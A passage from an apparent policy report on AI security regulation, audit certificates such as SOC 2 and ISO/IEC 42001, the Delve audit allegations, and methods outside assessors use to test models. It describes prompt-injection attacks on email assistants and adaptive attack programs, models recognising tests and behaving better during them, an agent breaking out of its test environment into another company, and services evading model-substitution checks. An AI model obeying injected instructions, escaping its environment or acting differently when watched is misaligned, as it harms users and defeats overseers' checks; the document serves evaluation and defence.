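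BSA also argues that companies would assess fewer risks to have fewer incidents to report. That seems unlikely, because the draft defines a risk by the possible harm to people, whether or not the company has listed it.

### No outside check in South Korea, and few fines

Article 32 does not require an outside audit or evaluation. The government offers money and advice to companies that seek safety certification or carry out impact assessments, but Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* describes participation as voluntary. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a breach.

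A company that neglects its Article 32 duties does not face an immediate fine. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), it can be fined for conduct such as disobeying a corrective order or refusing an inspection. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a very small sum for a large developer.

Even these powers are mostly on hold. The ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*), but it announced a grace period of at least one year. According to the US International Trade Administration, the ministry will generally defer investigations and fines during this period, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human-rights violations. Officials will therefore normally check compliance only after serious harm has occurred. The law firm Shin & Kim says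 the grace period also covers corrective orders. IAPP's critical article *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes documents in which the ministry sought an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

### The United Kingdom's voluntary code

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) deals much more directly with protection against attack. Its 13 principles range from staff training and secure design to the disposal of old models and data. They cover developers and "system operators", the organisations that put an AI system to use. The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but it is voluntary, so even the requirements apply only to companies that choose to follow it.

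On testing, the code makes these provisions:

- Developers shall test every model and system in a security assessment before releasing it.
- System operators shall test a system before deploying it, with the developer's help.
- Both should use independent security testers whose skills suit the system.
- Developers should share their findings with system operators.
- Developers should check that nobody can use a model's outputs to reconstruct its training data or other non-public details.
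- Developers should treat a major update as a new model and test it again.

The code also requires anyone who builds on a released model to re-run the evaluations on it instead of relying on the original results. It does not say how many attacks a tester should try or how many a system must withstand. It only recommends independent testing, so a company could meet every requirement with tests run entirely by its own staff.

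Where model weights could be confidential, the code requires that developers "shall put proportionate protections in place". Developers must also protect their APIs, for example by limiting how fast a customer can send queries, which makes it harder for an attacker to work out how the model functions. A reviewer could use the provision on weights to criticise a company that keeps weights on its laptops, but would still have to decide what protections are proportionate.

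The government planned from the start to turn the code into an international standard through ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications. ETSI published a technical specification based on the code in April 2025 and a full European standard, EN 304 223, in early 2026. Companies in any country can use the standard, and customers can write it into contracts. The standard is separate from those that CEN and CENELEC are writing for the EU's AI Act, and it does not turn the British code into law.

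In July 2024 Britain's newly elected government said it would seek to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models, but late in 2026 the country still had no such law. British law on personal data applies to AI developers, but the UK AI Security Institute's tests depend on the developers' cooperation.

### Choosing between a pass mark, a process and guidance

A pass mark saves regulators a lot of argument. An official in any Chinese province can count the unacceptable answers and compare the total with the limit, and a small company knows what it has to achieve. But a pass mark is useful only for things an assessor can count, and providers will concentrate on the parts of the assessment that have one. It may also look more scientific than it is. The Chinese standard gives no reason for requiring 90 per cent of answers to be acceptable rather than 85 or 99, and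 a single mark counts an insult and an incitement to terrorism as equal failures.

Requiring a process makes more sense when the regulator cannot list the dangers in advance. Few rule-makers would have thought to require a test for whether an agent would leave its test environment and break into another company, but a developer that has to look for risks throughout a model's life might find that one. The regulator then needs experts who can tell a serious assessment from a superficial one. Without them, it is in the same position as the Illinois auditor, who can confirm that a company followed its plan even if the plan is weak. 김 and 오마르 (2025), in *통합적 접근의 명암*, a Korean-language report from the American think tank ITIF, argue that South Korea's process-centred reporting duties add more administrative work than real accountability. That may be true in an ordinary year, but after an accident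 investigators could use the same reports to establish what the company knew and when.

Guidance is the quickest of the three to write and the easiest to change. It can also be more ambitious, because companies have less reason to oppose guidance they are free to ignore. In the British government's consultation, between 83 and 90 per cent of respondents supported each principle, though some might have objected if the principles had carried fines. But the government cannot enforce guidance, and it cannot easily learn whether the guidance works, because companies do not have to report whether they follow it.

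A regulator can also combine these methods. China, for example, sets numerical thresholds for content and checks records to assess protection against attack. A regulator could add a practical test, such as hiring people to try to steal the model's weights, but neither the Chinese standard nor Article 32 requires one.

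## What security certificates and attestation reports show

Business customers usually ask suppliers for a document from an outside examiner showing that they are secure, even when no law requires it. AI developers mostly offer the same documents as other software companies: a SOC 2 report, a certificate under the security standard ISO/IEC 27001 and, for sales to US federal agencies, an authorisation from FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services. A newer certificate, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company manages AI.

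OpenAI lists all four. Anthropic lists SOC 2 and both ISO certificates but no FedRAMP authorisation. In 2025, US federal agencies could still use its Claude models through Amazon's and Google's authorised clouds.

### Who issues them and what they cover

| | Who issues it | What the examiner judges | Period | What a customer can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | An accounting firm | Whether the company's controls met the profession's criteria | Usually 3 to 12 months | The full report, normally in confidence |
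| ISO/IEC 27001 | A certifying body | Whether the company runs a sound system for managing security risks | Three years, with a check at least yearly | A short certificate stating the scope |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certifying body | The same for risks from AI | The same | The same |
| FedRAMP | The programme itself or a federal agency | Whether a cloud service meets federal security requirements | Open-ended, with continuing reports | A public listing; agencies can also read the evidence |

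In a SOC 2 examination, the company chooses which products to include and which of five categories to have examined, though the security category is compulsory. According to the *Trust Portal*, OpenAI's latest report covers four of the categories for the period from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. It leaves out processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Customers with a portal account can read the report, and anyone can read the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate.

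It can be hard to tell from a company's website which products a certificate covers. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight enterprise products, which do not include free ChatGPT, and marks at least six for ISO/IEC 27001, but OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page lists only three services under that certificate. Anthropic's list likewise concerns its commercial products and refers users of Claude Free and Pro to a different page. OpenAI also writes that the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry has "evaluated" its business products, although the badge on the same page reads "Self-Assessment".

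FedRAMP sets more of the scope itself. The older Rev5 route tests a service against a long catalogue of federal controls, while the newer 20x route relies more on automated evidence. FedRAMP's public marketplace shows which route a service took and how much documentation and reporting the service must provide. OpenAI's Moderate-level authorisation covers separate government versions of ChatGPT and its API. OpenAI says agencies can see what the assessment covered and which security tasks remain their own, so each agency does not have to start its own review from scratch.

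### One control from start to finish

Suppose the chatbot company from the earlier example buys a SOC 2 report covering all of 2026, when 160 employees and contractors left. One criterion requires the company to remove people's access when they no longer need it. The profession publishes "points of focus" to help auditors apply each criterion. According to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, the 2022 points include retrieving equipment from remote employees who leave and cutting off their access immediately.

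The company describes its system, designs the control, and states that the IT department disables all of a person's accounts within one working day of their leaving.

The auditor asks the personnel department for a list of everyone who left during the year, and watches an employee produce it, because the company could otherwise omit cases that would look bad. The auditor picks 25 names at random and compares each person's last day with when the log-in system recorded their account as disabled. The company disabled 24 of the accounts by its deadline. The other belonged to a contractor and stayed open for 19 days because a manager forgot to tell anyone that the contractor had left.

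That is an exception, and the auditor records it in the report beside the description of the test. The auditor also checks whether anyone used the account during the 19 days and finds that nobody did. The company's quarterly review of accounts would have caught the mistake anyway. The company adds a reply saying that contractors' accounts now expire automatically, but the auditor does not examine the reply.

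The auditor then decides whether the company still met the criterion. Because only one account stayed open, nobody used it, and a second control was in place, the auditor would probably give a clean opinion. If ten of the 25 accounts had stayed open and nobody had noticed, the auditor would probably qualify the opinion, stating that the controls worked except in this respect. A report can therefore open with a clean opinion and list several exceptions later, which a customer who reads only the opinion will miss.

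Even with no exceptions in the sample, the company could have made mistakes. If it had been late with eight of the 160 leavers, a random sample of 25 would miss all eight about one time in four.

### Why the report may be silent on weights and prompt injection

The auditor could perfectly test whether former employees' accounts are removed and still never find the model weights on the engineers' laptops. Current engineers have permission to log in, and disabling a former employee's account doesn't delete a copy on a private drive.

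This happens because a SOC 2 examination starts from the service the company describes and the promises it has made to its customers. Most of those promises concern the customers' data. The servers that answer customers' questions hold copies of the weights, so ordinary controls such as encryption protect those copies to some extent. But the described system may exclude the computers on which a developer trains its next model, as well as test environments like the one from which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the examined part as the infrastructure behind its API and business products. Only customers can read the report, so the public cannot tell whether it covers weights.

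Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. An email might contain a line of white text telling an AI assistant to forward the user's files to a stranger. If the assistant obeys, it uses access it legitimately has, so data can leave the company even when every account and password is in order. The current criteria date from 2017 and the points of focus from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. The criteria do not specifically call for a control against prompt injection, though a company may add one.

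The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has proposed revised criteria for SOC 2 examinations and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). The new criteria would apply to examinations that begin on or after 31 December 2027. Fitzgerald (2026) explains in *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* that the draft cuts the number of criteria from 61 to 50 and adds points of focus on prompt manipulation, data poisoning and the monitoring of AI models. Fitzgerald works for a firm that sells compliance software, but the account is detailed and covers the draft's limits. Companies do not have to satisfy every point of focus, and guidance on applying the criteria to AI is still being prepared.

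Fitzgerald's list of AI topics does not include theft of model weights. The AICPA is also revising its rules for how a company describes its system (*CPA Practice Advisor's AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria (2026)*). Those rules may matter more for weight theft, because the auditor tests only what the description covers.

Even under the new criteria, an auditor would probably confirm only that a company had a filter against prompt injection and tested it regularly. Measuring how often attacks get past the filter requires an evaluation.

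### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a management system

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to an organisation rather than to its models, although the standard was written for AI. The company must decide who is responsible for AI, assess the risks and the effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. The certifying body first reads the documents and then checks that staff follow them. For example, it might pick one model release and ask to see the impact assessment and the name of the manager who approved it.

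Certification does not require attacking the model, so two developers could hold the same certificate even if one's model resists prompt injection far better than the other's. OpenAI's certificate covers its consumer and business products and its models, a wider scope than that of its SOC 2 report. This means that OpenAI manages them all under one system, not that each model passed a test. Anthropic accurately describes its own certificate as covering "our AI management system".

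The value of such a certificate depends on whether the certifying body understands AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds to the general rules for these bodies, which already forbid them to certify a management system they advised the company on. The new standard requires audit teams to have relevant knowledge of AI and governs how the body calculates the number of days an audit needs. This guards against a cheap two-day audit by people who know only ordinary IT. Anthropic first obtained its certificate in January 2025, before these rules existed, though its certifier could have applied them in later yearly checks.

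### AIUC-1 and RAND's security levels

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that arranges insurance for AI agents, created it in 2025. The standard covers subjects including security, safety, reliability and data handling. It combines a yearly audit with technical tests of the agent at least every quarter, in which testers try attacks such as prompt injection and look at what the agent does.

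In October 2026 the AICPA and the start-up launched a joint certification that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The certification is too new to have a track record. Its link with insurance is promising, because insurers lose money if a certified agent they cover fails, which gives them a reason to want strict tests. But AIUC-1 is aimed at businesses that sell or use agents, and a well-behaved agent may run on a model whose weights are easy to steal.

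RAND, an American research institute, addressed theft directly in a 2024 report on securing model weights. It defined five security levels by the attackers whom a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
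| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

RAND thought that nobody could yet reach level 5. The outside attackers described in the EU Code of Practice closely resemble those in RAND's level 3. Google has used RAND's levels in its safety framework to recommend how well it should protect models with particular dangerous capabilities. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had strengthened protection of its most capable models against most non-state attackers.

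A recommendation or an announcement does not prove that a company has reached a level. RAND does not issue certificates, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists an outside finding on any of the five levels among its credentials. No outsider seems to have publicly confirmed a leading developer's level.

Such a report would be hard to produce. To test level 3 by experiment, a developer would have to let a skilled team spend months trying to steal its weights, which might cost $1 million. No private firm can imitate a major intelligence agency, so for levels 4 and 5 an auditor would have to compare the developer's defences with RAND's list of measures and judge whether they were enough. Customers would still learn more from that judgment than from the developer's own word.

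### The allegations against Delve

All these documents are only as reliable as the examiner's work. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023 that investors valued at $300 million, sold software that helped companies prepare for SOC 2 and other checks, and connected them with audit firms. In December 2025, hundreds of its customers received an anonymous email saying that Delve had publicly exposed a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports, and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, replied that human error had exposed the spreadsheet, that the accusations were false and that the reports were valid.

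In March 2026 an anonymous group of customers published an analysis of the leaked files. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that the audit firms merely signed them. The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 of which had the same sentence about security software. Some drafts contained the auditor's tests and favourable conclusion before the customer had supplied a description of its system.

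All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because there had been none, and the same word was missing from that sentence in every report. They also all stated that no customer had left during the period and that no key staff or roles had changed significantly.

Delve denied the allegations. It said the similarities came from standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. According to Infinity Compliance, the company stated, "We have never signed an audit report," and compared itself to tax software, which helps people prepare a return without acting as their accountant. Delve also said that somebody had bought its services under false pretences, taken internal data and presented it out of context, according to a summary of press reports by UDLAP, a Mexican university.

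Many start-ups rent the same cloud servers and adopt the same policies, so templates can explain similar descriptions, but not easily how 259 companies all kept every customer. Delve called the leaked files drafts, but DeepDelver compared some with the published versions and found that only the signature had changed. However, the accusers are anonymous, and they say their own company adopted policies and evidence that it knew to be false. No criminal charge or court ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026, so the allegation of fraud remains unproved.

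The commercial consequences came faster. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, dropped the company, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Several customers, including the AI company Lovable, announced they were moving to competitors. Delve stopped working with some audit firms and offered customers new audits for free.

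In the accounting profession's peer reviews, accountants inspect a sample of another firm's work. After the allegations, the AICPA warned reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often not enough, and that if they see warning signs, such as implausibly quick work, they should compare several, often about five. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* states that examinations with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests do not meet professional standards. If the leaked reports are genuine, the work behind them would not meet those standards, whether or not anybody intended fraud.

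Peer review also comes late. A new audit firm can sell reports before anyone has reviewed its work, as Lema AI's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* points out. (Lema AI sells tools for checking suppliers, so it benefits from doubts about these reports.)

Customers could have noticed some of the problems sooner. DeepDelver's company negotiated a price of $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and 200 hours of penetration testing. Even if the whole price went to the testing, that would be only $30 an hour, with nothing left to pay an auditor. One leaked report claimed to cover all five SOC 2 categories but contained tests for only one. According to DeepDelver, many large customers never opened the report, but others asked to see the penetration test or the risk assessment, and the company lost several sales because it could not answer them honestly.

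### The case for certificates

Attackers often get in through a stolen password, an old account or a server that nobody has updated. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 auditors look for these failures, which a spy could also use to steal a developer's model weights. Checking for them every year is dull work that a fast-growing company might otherwise postpone. The checks also leave records of who had access to what, which auditors can use in a more thorough audit or in the yearly one that California will require.

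Certificates and reports also save effort. A bank with several hundred suppliers cannot inspect each of them, but it can ask all of them for a report based on the same criteria and concentrate on the suppliers whose reports list serious exceptions. A supplier can answer hundreds of customers with one document. This works only if customers check the dates, scope and exceptions. A SOC 2 report makes that possible because it describes the tests, while an ISO certificate gives customers much less information.

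It is harder to show that certificates prevent breaches. Companies that seek them may have been more careful to begin with, so a lower breach rate among certified companies would not prove that the audits helped.

Without waiting for the new criteria, a developer could name its model weights in its SOC 2 system description, include the computers on which it trains and stores them, and state who may copy them. The auditor would then have to test those controls just as it tests whether the accounts of people who leave are removed, and customers could read about any exceptions.

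## How outside assessors test a machine-learning model

Most of the certificates described above do not measure how a model behaves. An assessor who wants to measure it usually works through seven steps: define the claim to test, specify the attacker and the harm, agree on access to the model, choose the tests, run them, estimate the uncertainty, and report the results. Assessors carry out these steps in very different ways. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on protocols, on what outside evaluations should cover, or on how developers should disclose the results and act on them.

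### From a promise to a testable claim

Suppose the chatbot company from the earlier example launches an assistant that reads and answers customers' email, and advertises that it keeps their mail private. An assessor cannot test that promise until somebody decides what would break it. The company and the assessor might settle on two claims:

- In ordinary use, the assistant sends private information to the wrong person in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks.
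- A stranger who can only send emails to a customer cannot make the assistant forward that customer's files.

Most current assessments start from a much broader question about a model's abilities or tendencies. The most common mistake is to set the pass mark only after seeing the results, when the assessor and the developer may both be tempted to choose one the model has already met. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing down the questions, measurements and criteria for success before testing, as many scientists do.

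The claim also needs a scoring rule. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) points out that a failure rate depends on how the testers provoke failures and what they count as a failure, as well as on the model. If the assessor decides that revealing the time of a meeting counts as a leak, the assistant's failure rate may double without any change to the model.

### The attacker and the setting

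The claim about strangers requires a description of the attacker's skill, access, aims and number of attempts. A spammer who sends one message to a million people poses a different problem from a spy who spends a month on one executive. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies and evaluators seldom publish a substantive description of the attackers they have in mind, so readers often can't tell which kind of attacker a test covered.

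The setting of a test can affect the result as much as the attacker does. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for prompt injection against its model Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate reached 78.6 per cent without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. The coding result, though accurate, would be a poor guide for anyone planning to let the same model use a web browser.

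### The argument over black-box access

The assessor and the developer then agree on access, and most assessors get only the model's inputs and outputs. In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that this was too little for a rigorous audit. They cited the blind spots described earlier and what an assessor could do with more access.

An assessor with access to a model's internals can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for failures systematically instead of guessing. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models and then trying them on these closed ones. An assessor who can fine-tune the model can also find out whether a dangerous ability is absent or only suppressed, since a small number of harmful training examples can undo most of a model's safety training. This matters if the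 weights might leak or if customers can fine-tune the model. Internal documents also help by showing the assessor what the developer has already tested, so the assessor can look elsewhere.

Casper and colleagues suggested reducing the risk of leaks by giving assessors de facto white-box access, or having them work on the developer's premises, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors.

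*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time, which a developer and an assessor could negotiate separately. It proposes three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. The black-box level gives assessors more access than ordinary customers have. It can include a version of the model trained without refusals, a view of the model's written reasoning, and the option to switch off the filters around it. This answers part of the 2024 criticism, because an assessor with these options can tell a refusal by the model from a block by a filter without seeing the weights.

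Time is often the scarcest of the three. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, far less than the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. In that time, they can usually find obvious weaknesses but cannot design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. But if testing takes longer, the developer may change the model before release, and the results will then apply to an old version.

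Even full access to a model reveals little about how the developer uses it internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends embedded evaluation, which gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The EU's AI Office is also considering this kind of access. With it, evaluators could check, for example, whether the company's monitoring catches an agent that breaks its restrictions, and whether anybody reads the alerts. They would also see more trade secrets and take up more staff time. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded evaluation in September 2026, but *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that independent evaluation still relies on the goodwill of a few companies.

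### Choosing the tests

| Method | What the assessor needs | What often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks) | Inputs and outputs, and a scoring rule | The model has met the questions in training |
| Human red teaming | Skilled people, time, a realistic copy of the product | Results depend on who the testers are |
| Automated auditing agent | Inputs and outputs, plus other models to run and score the test | The model notices the test |
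| Test of safeguards | The product with and without its safeguards | Testers use only old, fixed attacks |
| Review of training data and software supply chain | Data, code, records of where each part came from | Records are incomplete |
| Inspection of internals | Activations (the model's internal signals) or weights | Researchers misread what they find |
| Check for model substitution | A reference copy, or the developer's help | Harmless settings look like a swap |

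For the email assistant, a set of ordinary tasks would test the claim about accidents, and red teaming would test the claim about strangers. Reviewing the data and inspecting the model's internals could suggest where to aim the attacks.

Automated auditing agents can test a model in many situations with little human effort. In Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, an "auditor" model plays the user and simulates the surroundings, such as replies from a company's computer system. It follows a short written brief, which might describe a conflict between professional duty and ethics. A "judge" model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested each model on 181 briefs with each of two auditors, and three judges scored every conversation, giving 1,086 scores per model.

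Many capable models recognise a test and behave better during it, which makes the results less reliable. Anthropic tried to make Petri's conversations more realistic by rewriting the briefs and adding a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor. On Claude models, the two changes together cut the rate of test recognition by a median of 47.3 per cent. Anthropic developed them by studying cases in which the model stated that it was being tested, and has no firm evidence of how much they reduce recognition that a model leaves unstated. The changes also made opportunities to misbehave less conspicuous, and some models missed them, so a better score might reflect inattention rather than good conduct.

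Petri 3.0 has an add-on that runs tests with a product's real system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and surrounding software. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people outside the company will regard Petri's results as neutral.

A test of safeguards should count false alarms as well as missed attacks, because a filter that blocks everything would stop every attack. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built pairs of web pages that differ only in whether they contain a prompt injection, and took most of the injections from real websites. GPT-6 Astra, the best general model at spotting injections, also flagged about one in seven clean pages. Some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one but obeyed the same injection while carrying out a task. An assessor therefore has to test an email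 assistant while it carries out tasks, not just ask the model whether an email looks suspicious.

Reviewing the training data can reveal problems that no reasonable set of test questions would find. Casper and colleagues cite reviews that found child-abuse material in widely used datasets after others had overlooked it. Reviewers can also look for signs of data poisoning. To check the software supply chain, the assessor lists the datasets, code libraries and pre-trained models that the developer downloaded, and compares each file's cryptographic fingerprint with the one its publisher gives. A match shows that nobody altered the file after the publisher computed the fingerprint, but the file may still contain a backdoor that was already there.

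Inspecting a model's internals can sometimes provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by echoing their politics. If a classifier can't predict from the model's internal signals whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model is less likely to adjust its answers to the user's politics. This is not proof, because a better classifier might succeed. Researchers have also planted faults in models to see whether such methods find them, as a later section describes.

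### Running the tests

Models often answer the same question differently, so an assessor who asks only once may miss failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that estimated failure rates were near zero after one or a few answers per prompt, rose with more answers and then levelled off. Failures occurred about 5.5 per cent of the time even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

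Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same tests on a model known to have the fault. If the testers can't provoke the fault in that model, not finding it in the email assistant is very little evidence that the assistant is free of it. Laboratories often build such models, but hardly any report how often the tests detected the fault.

Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to look at, store or train on test questions without the evaluators' consent. Evaluators can also add distinctive text to the questions, so that they may later be able to tell whether a model was trained on them.

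### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose the assessor runs the email assistant on 300 ordinary tasks and nothing leaks. If the true failure rate is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

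For a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a day at ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 per cent | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 per cent | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001 per cent | 100 |

If customers give the assistant ten million tasks a day, 300 clean trials are thus compatible with up to 100,000 leaks a day. The company needs about 3,000 clean trials to support its claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000.

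The true failure rate may be far below the upper bound, or even zero, which makes it hard to compare two good models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) observes that 2,000 runs typically produce no failures, either before or after further training. Both versions of the model then have the same upper bound, 0.15 per cent, so the test cannot show whether the training helped.

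Testing for rare catastrophes soon requires an impractical number of questions. Kaur looked at eight widely used test suites, the largest with 2,100 questions, and found them adequate for failures that happen about once in 100 tries but far too small for those that happen once in 10,000 tries or less often. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for the rarest harms instead of ever larger benchmarks.

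The rule also assumes that the scoring catches every failure, that the trials resemble real use and that they are independent. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before treating zero reported cases as reassuring. The trials must also resemble real use because results from 300 tasks in English can't reliably predict how often a model will fail for a customer who writes in Polish.

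Test results may not be independent when several tasks are versions of the same situation. Suppose the 300 tasks consist of ten versions each of 30 situations, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction divides the number of tasks by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. The 300 tasks then count as about 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1.9 per cent. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model when the grouping is strong.

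### Attackers who try again

If an attack works 1 per cent of the time and each try is independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. In 300 tries it is 95 per cent. A stranger can send 300 emails at almost no cost, so a 1 per cent success rate is not reassuring.

Real attempts are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. Independent attempts would have given about 38 per cent with ten and more than 99 per cent with 100. The gap is probably because some attacks suit a given situation and others never will, however often someone repeats them.

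An attacker who studies the assistant's reply to a failed email and changes the next one can do much better than one who keeps sending the same email, because the chance of success rises with each attempt. Chen and colleagues automated this process with a program that ran an agent on a page with an injection, analysed why the attack had failed, rewrote the injection and tried again until it succeeded or ran out of attempts. This raised the injections' success rate from only a few per cent of tasks to an average of 78.79 per cent across the agents tested.

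Adapting does not always help an attacker, though. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports an early experiment in which an automated attacker that could learn from its failures over ten turns did no better than one that repeated its first turn. The gain presumably depends on how much the attacker can learn from each failure and how well it uses that information. An assessor should therefore measure what a capable, adaptive attacker achieves with a realistic number of attempts. Extrapolating from single attempts could give an estimate that is much too high or much too low.

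Kaur warns that in adaptive testing, an expert who sends 100 probes, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial, not 100, so the 3/*n* rule doesn't apply to the probes. How well the red team distinguishes weak systems from sound ones matters more than the number of probes. Suppose it usually breaks into 90 per cent of weak systems and 10 per cent of sound ones. If it fails against the email assistant, the odds that the assistant is weak fall to a ninth of what they were. If the same team also broke into 85 per cent of sound systems, the odds would fall only to two-thirds of what they were. A high success rate alone therefore doesn't make a red team's failure strong evidence that a system is sound.

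### Checking that users get the tested model

An audit is of little use to customers if the service runs a different model from the one assessors tested. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes four kinds of substitute that a service might run, deliberately or by mistake: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a model from another family, or a version with further training.

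If a model's weights are public, an outsider can compare the service with a reference copy. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one answer from the service and several from the reference copy for each prompt. It scores the answers and records where the service's answer ranks among the others. If the two models are the same, the ranks will spread evenly over many prompts. An uneven pattern, such as a cluster near the bottom, suggests that the service is running a different model.

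*API-TAIL* (2026) deals with a harder case, in which a service sends only a small share of requests to a cheaper model. The checker needs many more answers because most of them are genuine. An undocumented system prompt or a different randomness setting can also make an honest service look dishonest. A service might evade the check by recognising the checker's prompts and sending those to the right model.

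An outside assessor has no reference copy of a closed model and needs the developer's help to verify which model is deployed. The assessor can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights during the test and later compare it with the weights on the live servers. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to confirm that the tested system is the deployed one at the second of their four AI Assurance Levels and above. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on the company's word.

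### The report and its expiry

A report should state what the assessor examined, what they left out and why, the level of assurance, and the conclusions and the reasoning behind them. For the email assistant, a useful conclusion might read: "In 3,000 ordinary tasks in November, this version leaked nothing, which puts the failure rate below about 0.1 per cent. One of four red-team campaigns made it forward a file, after 37 emails." These results narrowly support the company's claim about accidents but contradict its claim about strangers.

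Published reports are rarely this clear. In nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one measure of harmful behaviour reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. Even exact counts can be ambiguous. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that produced a worse response, but not the share of responses that were worse, which is closer to what users experience.

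An audit's level of assurance shows how thoroughly the assessor looked. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an audit at their first level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and last from a few weeks to a few months. It could find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It would miss abilities that only sophisticated methods reveal, undisclosed models, and deliberate concealment. An audit at the second level might cost $1 million or more and would rely mainly on evidence the auditors gathered themselves. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

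Suppose the company now adds a filter to stop the attack that worked. The red team's finding is then out of date, and so is the clean result on ordinary tasks, because the filter may change how the assistant handles normal mail. A month later the company lets the assistant read calendars. A stranger can now hide instructions in a meeting invitation, and nobody has tested that attack.

A change to the system prompt can substantially affect how safely a model behaves. In its report on the models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic describes child-safety problems that it largely fixed by updating the system prompt on its claude.ai website. A business that uses a model through the API and writes its own system prompt would not automatically get such a fix, so a good test result on the website might not hold for that business's customers.

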